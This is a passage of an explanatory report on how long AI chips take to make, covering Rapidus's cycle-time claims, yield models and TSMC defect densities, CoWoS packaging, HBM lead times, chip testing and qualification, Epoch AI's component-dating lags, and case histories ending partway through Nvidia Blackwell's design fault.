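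There is little published evidence for the speedup. Koike labeled the figures as in-house research data. An earlier Rapidus presentation, *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), relied on a simulation from a 2000 paper by an A. Koike, presumably the same person. The simulation appears to show that single-wafer processing cuts cycle time by 40% with lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13. Going from 120 days to 50 is a 58% cut, so the target may well assume the smaller lots.

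A machine that processes one wafer at a time usually produces less than one that processes a batch, so the factory needs more machines or has to accept lower output. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warned that single-wafer processing would make the chips more expensive and could lengthen cycle times. Whether cycle times lengthen depends on how many machines Rapidus buys for each step and how busy it keeps them.

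Rapidus started quickly. It broke ground on its factory in Hokkaido in September 2023, put in its first lot of wafers on June 16, 2025, and had test results from 2-nanometer transistors by July 10, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025*. The article gives the time from first lot to test results as 12 days, but its dates are 24 days apart. Engineers can test transistors before a wafer has all its wiring layers, so neither figure is necessarily the time needed to make a complete chip. The factory was also nearly empty, so the wafers had few others to wait for. Koike did not disclose how many of the first chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025).

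Progress since then has been slower. As of July 2026, Rapidus still had no customer committed to a large order (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). By November it could make working transistors but reportedly not working SRAM, the fast memory built into every advanced processor (Shilov, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, 2026). Rapidus replied that it still planned to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

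Three weeks later Rapidus delayed its most important products, high-end AI chips, to fiscal 2028 or later, which means April 2028 at the earliest. It now expects to make standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that attributes the delay to the design kit for the AI chips, which has become harder to finish as customers ask for more. TSMC had been making 2-nanometer chips for Apple in steady volume since the summer of 2026.

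The 50-day target may still be right, since problems with memory cells and design kits are different from problems with queues. But one argument for a fast factory is that engineers learn more quickly when they get the results of each experiment sooner. Between July 2025 and November 2026 there was time for almost ten consecutive 50-day experiments, or four 120-day ones. If the reports about SRAM are right, either the pilot line was running well below its target speed or the extra experiments weren't enough.

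Rapidus seems not to have published a measured cycle time for complete chips. Even a short cycle time on the pilot line would leave some doubt, because conventional machines are also fast when few wafers are waiting for them. Cycle times will be more informative when the factory approaches its planned 25,000 wafers a month and Rapidus has to decide how much expensive equipment it can afford to leave idle.

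## Yield: what the statistics show about learning to make a chip well

Rapidus wants to process wafers quickly partly so that its engineers can find and fix manufacturing faults sooner. Every chip maker has faults to fix when a process is new, and many of the chips on its early wafers don't work. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 square centimeters, which is close to the largest die that a scanner can print in one exposure. The yield is the share of dies that are fit to sell, and on a new node it can take more than a year to raise it from a very low level to a good one.

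### Random defects

The simplest yield model treats killer defects, such as specks of dust that break a wire, as if they fell on the wafer at random like raindrops. The defect density *D* is their average number per square centimeter. Take a die of area *A* and divide it into *n* tiny squares. Each square has a chance of about *AD*/*n* of containing a defect, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *AD*/*n*)^*n*. As the squares get smaller, this approaches the Poisson yield model:

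*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

The product *A* × *D* is the average number of defects per die. If it equals 1, the yield is 37% rather than zero, because some dies have two or three defects and others have none.

An AI die of 8 square centimeters has four defects on average at a density of 0.5 per square centimeter, so its yield is exp(−4), or about 2%. At 0.1 the yield is 45%, and at 0.05 it is 67%. A phone processor of 1 square centimeter would yield 61% at a density of 0.5. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) could therefore describe anything below 0.5 as usually good, although almost all large AI dies would be defective at that density.

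*Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* describes the Poisson model's predictions for large chips as "badly pessimistic". Real defects tend to cluster, and a second defect does no further harm to a die that is already ruined. Suppose half the wafers have 0.02 defects per square centimeter and the other half have 0.18. The average is still 0.1, but the 8-square-centimeter die yields 85% on the good wafers and 24% on the bad ones, for an average of 54% instead of 45%.

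If the defect density varies from die to die according to a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like curve for positive quantities, averaging the Poisson yield over it gives the negative binomial model:

*Y* = (1 + *AD*/*c*)^(−*c*)

A small *c* means strong clustering, and as *c* becomes very large, the formula approaches the Poisson model. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), which estimates the cost of building processors from several dies, describes this formula as one of the most widely used.

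### Rescuing flawed dies

Even when defects don't cluster, designers can raise yields by selling chips with some faulty cores. An AI processor consists largely of identical cores, and the software works regardless of which ones are missing. If a die has 144 cores covering 60% of its area, and the designer sells any chip with at least 132 working cores, a defect in one core no longer ruins the whole chip. More than 12 faulty cores would be extremely rare at any of the defect densities below. Only the other 3.2 square centimeters have to be perfect, so the yield is roughly exp(−3.2 × *D*).

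| Defects per cm² | Phone-sized die, 1 cm² | AI die, 8 cm² | AI die with clustered defects (*c* = 3) | AI die with up to 12 cores off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 49% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 69% | 85% |

The last column uses the Poisson model. A real chip's yield might be even higher, since designers also build spare rows into its memory. The drawback is that every chip carries 12 cores that its designer can't rely on.

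Switching off cores also makes further yield learning less valuable. Halving the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 gives 49% more usable chips per wafer if every core has to work, but only 17% more if up to 12 can fail. So once a node is mature, better yield can't add much to the world's supply of AI chips.

Smaller dies also improve yield. If a manufacturer builds a chip from two dies of 4 square centimeters, 67% of the dies work at a density of 0.1 defects per square centimeter. The manufacturer can test the dies before joining them, so a bad one doesn't waste a good one. Assembly losses and the extra area needed for connections offset some of this gain.

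### Bad layouts and slow chips

Some faults have little to do with chance. A pattern of wires can obey all the foundry's design rules and still print badly, and then every copy of the chip has the same weak spot. TSMC had this problem at its 40-nanometer node. Mark Liu, then a TSMC executive, told analysts in 2009 that yields varied widely between products and that low yields were mainly due to layout, as Dick James recounts in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*. TSMC responded with software that adjusted layouts in ways the rules didn't cover.

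A die without defects can still be unfit to sell if its transistors switch too slowly or leak too much current. Slight differences in the width of a line or the thickness of a film are enough to cause either problem. The designer may be able to sell a slow chip at a lower clock speed, but a chip that uses too much power is harder to sell for data centers, where each rack has a fixed supply of power and cooling.

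These losses compound. If 45% of dies survive random defects, 80% of those survive layout faults, and 90% of the remainder meet the speed and power limits, the final yield is 32%. Halving the defect density would raise it only to 48%. To raise it further, engineers would have to adjust the process to suit the chip, or change the layout, which requires new masks.

### The learning loop

Engineers improve yield by repeatedly finding defects, tracing their causes and changing the process. Inspection machines photograph wafers between steps and compare neighboring dies, since any difference may be a defect. When the wafers are finished, electrical tests show which dies fail and how. Specialists cut open a few of the failed dies, examine them under an electron microscope and try to trace the fault to its cause, such as a cleaning step that leaves residue. Engineers change that step, then wait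 for new wafers to find out whether the change worked.

This requires the people who run the process to work closely with the people who developed it. TSMC therefore ramps its newest node in Taiwan, near its research staff, as chief executive C.C. Wei explained on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Most of each loop is spent waiting for the factory to process wafers. With a cycle time of 120 days and three weeks for testing, analysis and deciding what to change, a full loop takes 141 days, so a factory can complete about 2.6 loops a year. With hot lots that take 50 days, it could complete about five.

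Engineers partly make up for this by running many experiments at once. They can also apply a fix to any wafer that hasn't yet reached the affected step, so a change to one of the last wiring layers shows up in finished chips within days or weeks. But some faults stay hidden until engineers have removed a bigger one, so engineers can only fix those one after another.

To get answers sooner, engineers use short loops, in which a wafer goes through only the steps under study. A wafer with only two wiring layers may be ready in a few days. Instead of a real circuit, it carries simple test structures, such as a long snaking wire that stops conducting if it breaks anywhere, or two interlocking combs that conduct only if something bridges the gap. Factories put similar structures in the narrow lanes between the dies on ordinary wafers, where they can measure transistors long before the last layers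 are done.

Short loops miss faults that arise only when all the steps are combined, and small experiments miss rare faults. At its 180-nanometer node, TSMC tried a new insulating material that passed all the research department's reliability tests but showed problems in volume production. Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran research and development, recalled that the team worked through Christmas, New Year and Chinese New Year to put the old material back, and that the process still came out late.

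A chipmaker therefore learns from high-volume production as well as earning income from it. A fault that ruins one die in 10,000 probably won't appear on 20 test wafers, which hold only 1,300 large dies. TSMC names production volume and product variety as the main drivers of improvement, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025). N2 has an advantage in variety. By July 2026, customers had taped out four times as many designs for it as they had for the 3-nanometer process at the same stage, according to Sherri Wang's *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (2026). Tape-outs are a poor guide to volume, however, because a few large customers get most of a new node's first wafers.

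### What TSMC has published

Foundries treat their yields as trade secrets, and most of the figures available to outsiders are ones a foundry chose to release. The most useful are several years old. Cutress reported that TSMC's N7 process had reached 0.09 defects per square centimeter three quarters after volume production began. N5 was at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, early in its volume production, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 the following quarter. Under the Poisson model, an 8-square-centimeter die would yield 49% at N7's defect density and about 43% at N5's. Cutress thought EUV had helped N5 by removing process steps, each of which could introduce a defect.

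In April 2025 TSMC showed defect-density curves for N7, N5, N3 and N2, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. It said that N2, then two quarters from mass production, had a lower defect density than the other three did at the same point. Tom's Hardware gave no absolute values and used ChatGPT to redraw the chart, so numbers read off the curves would be unreliable. The comparison also depends on when TSMC considers mass production to have started, because a node looks better at the same point if TSMC waits another quarter before declaring it ready.

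N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. In April 2026, TSMC said N2's yield was improving faster than that of the 3-nanometer process had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). That month, TSMC also reported better yields and defect densities for dies of more than 500 square millimeters, the category that matters most for AI, but gave no figures (Nenni, *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, 2026). In October, it still described N2's yield only as good, according to a Chinese transcript of the earnings call (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

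TSMC's accounts provide a partial check. N2 made up 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, so its sales roughly tripled. Customers clearly want the wafers, but they usually pay by the wafer, so the revenue doesn't show how many good chips they got from each one. Profit margins are just as hard to interpret. In July TSMC expected the N2 ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, but the cost of new machines would reduce the margin even if every die worked.

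TSMC seems unlikely to be lying to its investors about any of this, and its claims about which node learned faster are probably right. The bigger problem is selection, because a company can choose not to show a disappointing curve. Even an accurately reported defect density can mislead, because it depends on the yield model used to calculate it. If 20% of the dies in the example work, the Poisson model implies a density of 0.20, while the negative binomial model with *c* = 3 implies 0.27. Some figures also cover only part of the process. TSMC announced a density of 0.014 in early 2006, far below what it later reported for N7 and N5. James mentions this figure while discussing a new lithography technique, so it may well count only the defects that technique caused.

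### Ninety percent of a test memory

While a process is in development, TSMC tends to report the yield of a test memory, a 256-megabit block of SRAM. Memory packs transistors tightly, and each bit has an address, so engineers know where to look when one fails.

The average yield of this memory on N2 rose from around 35% in April 2023 to around 70% in March 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC performance and yields of 2nm on track* (2024). Some batches had passed 80% by that spring's symposium. Under the Poisson model, a yield of 35% means 1.05 faults per memory and 70% means 0.36, so TSMC removed about two-thirds of the faults in 11 months. At that pace, cutting a defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 would take about 16 months. The pace will vary by node and stage, but the estimate gives some idea of why a new process takes so long.

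TSMC gave the next figure of this kind in July 2026, for A14, the node it plans to put into risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that an internal "product-like" test chip had shown a memory yield close to 90%. N2's figure was just over 80% about a year and a half before its volume production, and A14 is at least that far from its own. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) also reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 did at this stage. But Wei put A14's device performance (the speed of its transistors) at close to 90%, presumably of the target, whereas N2's was already over 90% in spring 2024.

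The yield of nearly 90% for A14 comes from a tiny test memory, so it doesn't mean that nearly 90% of A14 AI chips would work today. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* worked through the same problem for N5, for which TSMC reported an 80% yield and whose test memory covered about 5.4 square millimeters. If the 80% referred to the memory alone, a die of 100 square millimeters would yield only 5.4%. If it referred to a larger test chip, the same die would yield 32%, with a defect density of 1.27 per square centimeter. TSMC's paper didn't make clear which it meant.

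An AI die of 800 square millimeters is about 149 times the size of that memory. If A14's memory is the same size and the whole die were as prone to defects per unit of area, the chance of a perfect die would be 0.9^149, or less than one in six million.

That is far too pessimistic, as N5's history shows. A defect density of 1.27 during risk production would have had to fall about twelvefold to reach the 0.10 to 0.11 that TSMC reported in August 2020. Part of the drop was surely real. But memory cells use some of the smallest transistors on a chip and can fail because of variations that would be harmless elsewhere. In a finished product, spare rows can also replace many of the bad cells.

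In other ways the memory is too easy a test. It repeats one carefully tuned pattern, while a processor contains many different layouts, any of which may have a systematic fault. The memory also doesn't have to meet a customer's limits on speed and power. TSMC checks test chips and products separately. For N16HV, a process for display drivers, it verified the yield of customers' test chips in 2025 and left the validation of production yield until 2026.

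### A new chip on a familiar node

Random defects depend mostly on the factory's process rather than the chip's design. A company that brings a new design to the 3-nanometer node today benefits from what TSMC has learned since volume production started there in late 2022. Suppose one company makes the 144-core die on a node with a defect density of 0.1, and a competitor makes the same die on a new node at 0.5. The first gets about 47 usable chips from each wafer and the second about 13, so the second needs 3.6 times as many wafers for the same number of chips.

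Phone processors are better suited to a new node because they are small. TSMC expected them to be the first products on N5, and by making them it learned much of what it later needed for larger dies. On N2, AI customers and phone makers both wanted chips early in the ramp. Smaller dies and spare cores now make an early start more practical for AI chips, but starting early still takes more wafers per working chip.

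TSMC uses a node's maturity as a selling point. In a press release that user nl (2026) reposted in *TSMC 2026 Technology Symposium Santa Clara 22 April 2026*, TSMC says that N2U, a variant of N2 planned for 2028, builds on the "process maturity and strong yield performance" of the 2-nanometer family.

Engineers still have some learning to do when they make a new chip on an old node. The layout may contain a pattern that no earlier customer used, and they have to find the clock speed and voltage at which enough dies pass. If they can fix a problem by adjusting the process or switching off a few more cores, the ramp may hardly slow down. But a fault in the layout may still force a respin, even on a mature node.

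## Packaging, memory and testing: what happens after the wafer is finished

When a wafer comes off the production line, its dies are still joined together, and no one yet knows which of them work. Epoch AI estimates that turning them into finished AI chips takes another two to three months, including about eight weeks after the wafer is cut. ECIA gives four to eight weeks for final assembly and test, but its guide covers electronic components in general, most of which have much simpler packages.

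### From wafer to package

The factory first probes the wafer with a machine that presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die, switches the die on and runs test patterns through it. The results show which dies to throw away and which faulty cores to switch off. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies.

In an ordinary package, the die sits directly on a substrate, a small circuit board that links it to the rest of the computer. An AI processor has too many connections to its memory for this arrangement. Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, has 2,048 data connections, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples*. CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) therefore adds an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry.

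Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC explain the process in a 2023 paper, *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*. TSMC makes the interposers on a separate wafer, with copper connections running vertically through the silicon. It places tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer and attaches them with solder bumps 30 to 60 micrometers apart. Resin fills the gaps and protects the joints. TSMC then cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each one on a substrate, often under a metal lid that carries away heat.

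AI chips have become so large that their interposers are hard to make. A scanner can expose only about 830 square millimeters at once, so TSMC stitches together four exposures to make a 2,500-square-millimeter interposer. At most 28 of these fit on a wafer, and a single defect can ruin one. A newer version, CoWoS-L, replaces the large piece of silicon with several small silicon bridges set in resin. TSMC tests the bridges first and uses only the good ones. At 0.02 defects per square centimeter, the Poisson model gives a yield of 61% for the large interposer and 98% for a bridge of 1 square centimeter. CoWoS-L has been in volume production since 2024, according to TSMC's *CoWoS*, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips use it.

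TSMC can make either kind of interposer while the processors are still in the wafer factory, so this work needn't add to the total time.

### When one bad part ruins a package

A Blackwell package contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of the ten parts has a 99% chance of being sound and properly attached, and failures are independent, the chance that the whole package works is 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 98% per part, it falls to 82%. Failures aren't always independent, because the materials expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package and break many joints at once.

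Taking a package apart without damaging it is very difficult, so when one fails, all its parts are usually lost. Memory accounts for most of the loss. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers spent $31.5 billion on HBM, $8.3 billion on CoWoS and $7 billion on processor wafers. Probing the dies before assembly costs little by comparison. If TSMC attached two untested dies with a yield of 67% each, only 45% of packages would have two good dies, and the other 55% would each waste eight stacks of good memory.

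Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 95% to 99% for the older type of CoWoS, which uses a single silicon interposer. To match that, each part in a ten-part package would need to succeed 99.5% to 99.9% of the time. The yield for CoWoS-L started lower and improved through 2025.

A low packaging yield mainly wastes chips, but it can also cause delays. At a 90% yield, a designer that wants 100,000 Blackwell-type chips needs parts for about 111,000, including 889,000 HBM stacks instead of 800,000. If it orders only 800,000 stacks, about 10,000 of its chips must wait for more memory, which takes over half a year to make.

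### Why the memory has to start first

HBM begins as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker etches holes into the silicon and fills them with copper so signals can pass straight through each die. Hsu (2025), in slides for the research firm TrendForce, describes the next steps. The memory maker adds solder bumps to the front of the wafer, fixes it to a temporary carrier, grinds the back until the wafer is very thin and adds bumps there too. It then removes the carrier, stacks the dies and seals them in resin. A stack has 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*.

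Stacking is slower when the manufacturer presses and heats each die as it goes onto the stack than when it melts all the solder joints at once. With either method, the manufacturer tests the finished stack as a unit before sending it to the packaging plant, as mkwsemiconductors explains in *Five Fun HBM Facts*.

TrendForce (2024) reports that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than ordinary server memory. The memory dies alone take four months, according to a Korean press report that the Telegram channel Offshore reposted. Processor wafers take three to five months, including probing and cutting. The memory maker therefore has to start its wafers one to three months before the foundry does for both to reach the packaging plant on the same day.

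That forces the designer to commit early. In the example, chip B tapes out in January and its production wafers start around the end of summer. Memory production must start in early summer, when engineers have only just begun testing the first samples and may still find a fault that requires a respin. If they do, the memory goes into storage until the processors are ready.

In late 2025, Nvidia divided its provisional HBM4 orders for systems due in the fall of 2026 among suppliers, according to Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *Samsung HBM4 Reportedly to Ship First After Lunar New Year* (2026). *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026) reports that SK Hynix had agreed on HBM volumes and prices for 2027 with its main customers by October 2026.

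#### Customer qualification

A new generation of HBM also needs its own tape-out, samples and customer tests. SK Hynix sent out samples of HBM3E in August 2023 and began mass production seven months later, according to TweakTown. HBM4 was a bigger change. TrendForce reported that SK Hynix taped it out in the last quarter of 2024. Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (2026) says mass-production shipments to Nvidia began at the end of June 2026. HBM4 therefore took 18 to 21 months to go from tape-out to mass-production shipments, as long as many processors take.

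An improved version of a memory chip can pass testing faster. Samsung began shipping HBM4E samples in May 2026, and the memory reportedly passed Nvidia's tests in late September, though Samsung hadn't confirmed this when HardverFokusz.hu published *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026). SK Hynix supplied samples in the second quarter and was still going through certification in late October, according to 박's *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"* (2026).

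It is often unclear which tests a supplier has passed. On February 9, 2026, TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung's HBM4 had cleared Nvidia's quality tests and won purchase orders. Four days later, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) put Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all in the final stages of validation. According to 钟's *英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in early June that all three had qualified. The reports may differ because the memory passed on its own before it passed as part of a complete system.

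Memory makers don't always wait for the result. According to the report that Offshore reposted, all three were making HBM4 before they had official orders, because Nvidia would otherwise have missed its launch date. This saves months, but the supplier may be left with memory that it can't sell. Yields also take time to settle. Earlier HBM generations needed at least two quarters of learning, according to TrendForce (2024).

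Even a small change to HBM can take most of a year. In August 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of HBM4 stacks with 8 memory dies instead of 12, according to Wang's *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (2026). Shorter stacks are easier to cool and build. If each added die has a 99% chance of success, 92% of 8-die stacks work, compared with 89% of 12-die stacks. The same number of memory dies also makes 50% more stacks at the shorter height. On SK Hynix's October earnings call, managers said customers were choosing shorter stacks to build more accelerators from a limited memory supply, as 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

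Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (2026) reported in October that the two suppliers were aiming to start volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027, seven to ten months after the reported request. The August report was about Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and the October one was about the later Rubin Ultra, so they may describe different orders.

### Tests that every chip goes through

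*Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026) reports that in 2000, makers of high-performance chips normally relied on probing and a final test after packaging. They have since added system-level test and burn-in.

The final test checks that the packaged chip works and measures its speed and power, so the designer can sort chips into grades. Burn-in runs the chip at high temperature and voltage to make weak chips fail before a customer gets them. In the system-level test, a machine puts the chip in a socket on a computer board, where it boots an operating system and runs software (Berry, 2026, *HPC Chip Complexity Drives Need for Integrated Test Cell Solutions for SLT*). Lee (2026), who works for the test-equipment maker Teradyne, says this test catches unstable power supply, weak connections and problems caused by heat. Such faults may appear only when the whole chip is working hard.

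The tests are long by industry standards. Data Gravity's *The Chip Testing Bottleneck*, an investor's newsletter, estimates that a phone processor spends 30 to 60 seconds on the tester and a Blackwell-class chip well over 20 minutes. Electronic Design's *System-Level Test for Next-Generation AI and HPC Devices* reports that some test sequences for AI chips and other large devices run for more than two hours.

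Chips can be tested at the same time in separate sockets, so the delay depends mostly on the number of sockets. An order of 20,000 chips at two hours each needs 40,000 socket-hours, which takes less than two days with 1,000 sockets running nonstop and 17 days with 100. Each chip has to go through its tests in order, but the first chips of a batch can ship while the last are still being packaged. Testing therefore can't take up most of the eight weeks after cutting. Much of that time probably goes to waiting, as in the wafer factory, and to transport between plants.

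The finished chips then go to a server builder, which also tests the complete rack, because a loose cable or a leaking pipe can stop dozens of good chips from working. There are few good public figures for how long this takes. Huang said in June 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production and that complete systems would ship in the fall, which suggests a few months between large-scale chip production and delivery.

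### Qualifying a new design

Unlike routine tests, which find defective individual chips, qualification is a one-time check that the design itself will last, so repeat orders don't need it. Engineers wear out a sample of chips much faster than normal use would. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, sets out a baseline for qualifying new products and changes to existing processes in *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2022).

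Hu and colleagues used JEDEC tests to qualify CoWoS-L. After exposing the packages to moisture, they cycled them between −40°C and 125°C 1,500 times, held them at 110°C and 85% humidity for 264 hours, and stored them at 150°C for 1,500 hours. The storage test alone takes about nine weeks. Another common test runs chips at high temperature. The standard version in the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-883G* (1993) lasts at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125°C.

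Heat can stand in for time because many kinds of wear are chemical or physical processes that speed up as temperature rises. Engineers usually estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *T*₁ is the temperature in normal use and *T*₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvins. *E* is the energy needed to start the wear, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, a chip ages 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so a 1,000-hour test simulates almost nine years of use. For a chip that normally runs at 75°C, the factor is only 19 and the test simulates about two years. Engineers can also raise the voltage to simulate a longer period.

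Humidity tests use the same idea. For parts that absorb moisture quickly, JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats 96 hours at 130°C as equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85°C. But engineers can't keep raising the temperature to shorten the tests, because at some point solder melts or materials break down in ways that would never happen in a data center.

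Testing more chips doesn't shorten the test either, though it makes the result more certain. If 1% of the chips made to a design would fail the test, a sample of 230 would still have a 10% chance of showing no failures. This is one reason to keep burning in every chip after the design has qualified.

Engineers can shorten qualification by running different stress tests on different samples at the same time, so the total time is close to that of the longest test rather than the sum of them all. Suppliers can also do part of the work before the processor exists. In 2023, a year before volume production of CoWoS-L, TSMC published results from a test package with long chains of connections that showed whether any joint had broken.

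Once the processor samples arrive, stress tests can run alongside debugging. A company in a hurry can start production wafers before it has the results, since the stress tests take nine weeks and the wafers take three to four months. If the samples fail, the company may have to scrap those wafers, and a respin can mean repeating some of the tests.

### How Epoch AI dates a chip's components

Sales figures show when a customer got a chip, but the chip used up scarce factory capacity earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset that corrects for this. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, it estimates how much of the world's processor wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM went to Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI starts from chip sales, adjusts for unsold stock and shifts the use of each component back by a fixed lag:

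| Component | Assumed lag before sale | Range | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks | Foundry finishes the wafer |
| CoWoS | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks | Chip enters packaging |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks | Chip enters packaging |

A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the processor wafers to the quarter before the sale. If a company sells 1.3 million chips between April and June, the wafers for 1 million of them count toward January to March. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of CoWoS and HBM to the earlier quarter.

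These lags leave out the longest parts of production. The foundry starts a processor wafer about half a year before the sale and finishes it ten weeks before the sale. Production of an HBM stack starts about eight months before the sale, and the stack enters packaging eight weeks before the sale.

The dataset is most useful for showing which component was scarce. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from around two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025, so the main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS was also in short supply in September 2026.

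But the dataset can't show how long packaging takes, because Epoch AI took the eight-week figure from industry sources as an assumption. Small changes in the lags also affect the quarterly figures. Epoch AI's FAQ gives 12 weeks for processor wafers instead of 10, which in the example above would move the wafers for another 200,000 chips into the earlier quarter. Annual totals change much less, and Epoch AI has more confidence in them. They agree well with outside estimates. For example, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimated 192,000. But this agreement is only a weak test of the lags.

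Chips can also sit in storage for much longer than any of these lags. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia had finished more than a third of them by the middle of that year. Epoch AI corrects for large stocks that it knows about. It has no separate lag for new designs, whose first chips may have to wait for qualification or for packaging yields to improve. The true lag is therefore probably longer than Epoch AI assumes for a chip early in its ramp.

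## Case histories: how long recent AI chips took from tape-out to volume

Epoch AI's fixed lags suit chips that are already in steady production. For new designs, the best evidence is the dates for individual chips. The table gives these dates for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin, OpenAI's Jalapeño and two Intel server processors. The Intel processors aren't AI chips, but an unusual amount is publicly known about how often Intel had to correct them. Dates are marked S if the company stated them, R if journalists or analysts reported them, and I if they are inferred from other dates.

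| Chip | Tape-out | Announced | First samples | First production shipments | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | By March 2024 (I) | March 2024 (R) | May–July 2024 (S) | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 (S) | Same quarter (I) |
| Rubin | By October 2025 (I) | January 2026 (S) | February 2026 (S) | Aug–Oct 2026 (R) | Same quarter (I) |
| Jalapeño | Autumn 2025 (I) | June 2026 (S) | By June 2026 (S) | End of 2026, planned (S) | — |
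| Ice Lake | 2018 (R) | — | December 2018 (R) | April 2021 (R) | Second half of 2021 (R) |
| Sapphire Rapids | By March 2020 (I) | — | June 2020 (R) | Late 2022, forecast (R) | Early 2023, forecast (R) |

The tape-out dates for Blackwell and Rubin are the latest plausible ones, because even a hurried chip takes about four months to get from tape-out to customer samples: about two weeks for the first masks, seven for a hot lot (a batch of wafers rushed through the fab), four for packaging and perhaps another four in the lab. The actual tape-outs were probably earlier. Blackwell therefore took at least seven months from tape-out to its first production shipments, and Rubin took at least nine. Jalapeño should take a little over a year if OpenAI keeps to its plan.

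Nvidia's chips reached high volume almost as soon as they went on sale. Fortune (2025) reported $11 billion in sales for Blackwell's first quarter, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported $20 billion for Rubin. To sell that much, Nvidia must have started the wafers about half a year earlier, which means much of the ramp happened before customers received any chips.

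### Blackwell's fault

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and said it would ship in the second quarter, according to TechCentral. Customers got samples between May and July. In early August, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report by the news site The Information that a design flaw would delay the chips. Nvidia confirmed part of this on August 28, and its *Form 8-K* (2024) mentions "a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". In October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip had worked but a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault".

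None of these statements identifies the faulty part. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, reported rumors of two redesigns, one of the small silicon bridges that connect the two processor dies inside the package, and one of the processor die's top few metal layers and solder bump pattern. Blackwell was the first high-volume product in CoWoS-L packaging, which Patel and colleagues say was risky because the bridges need very accurate placement and the package can warp when heated.

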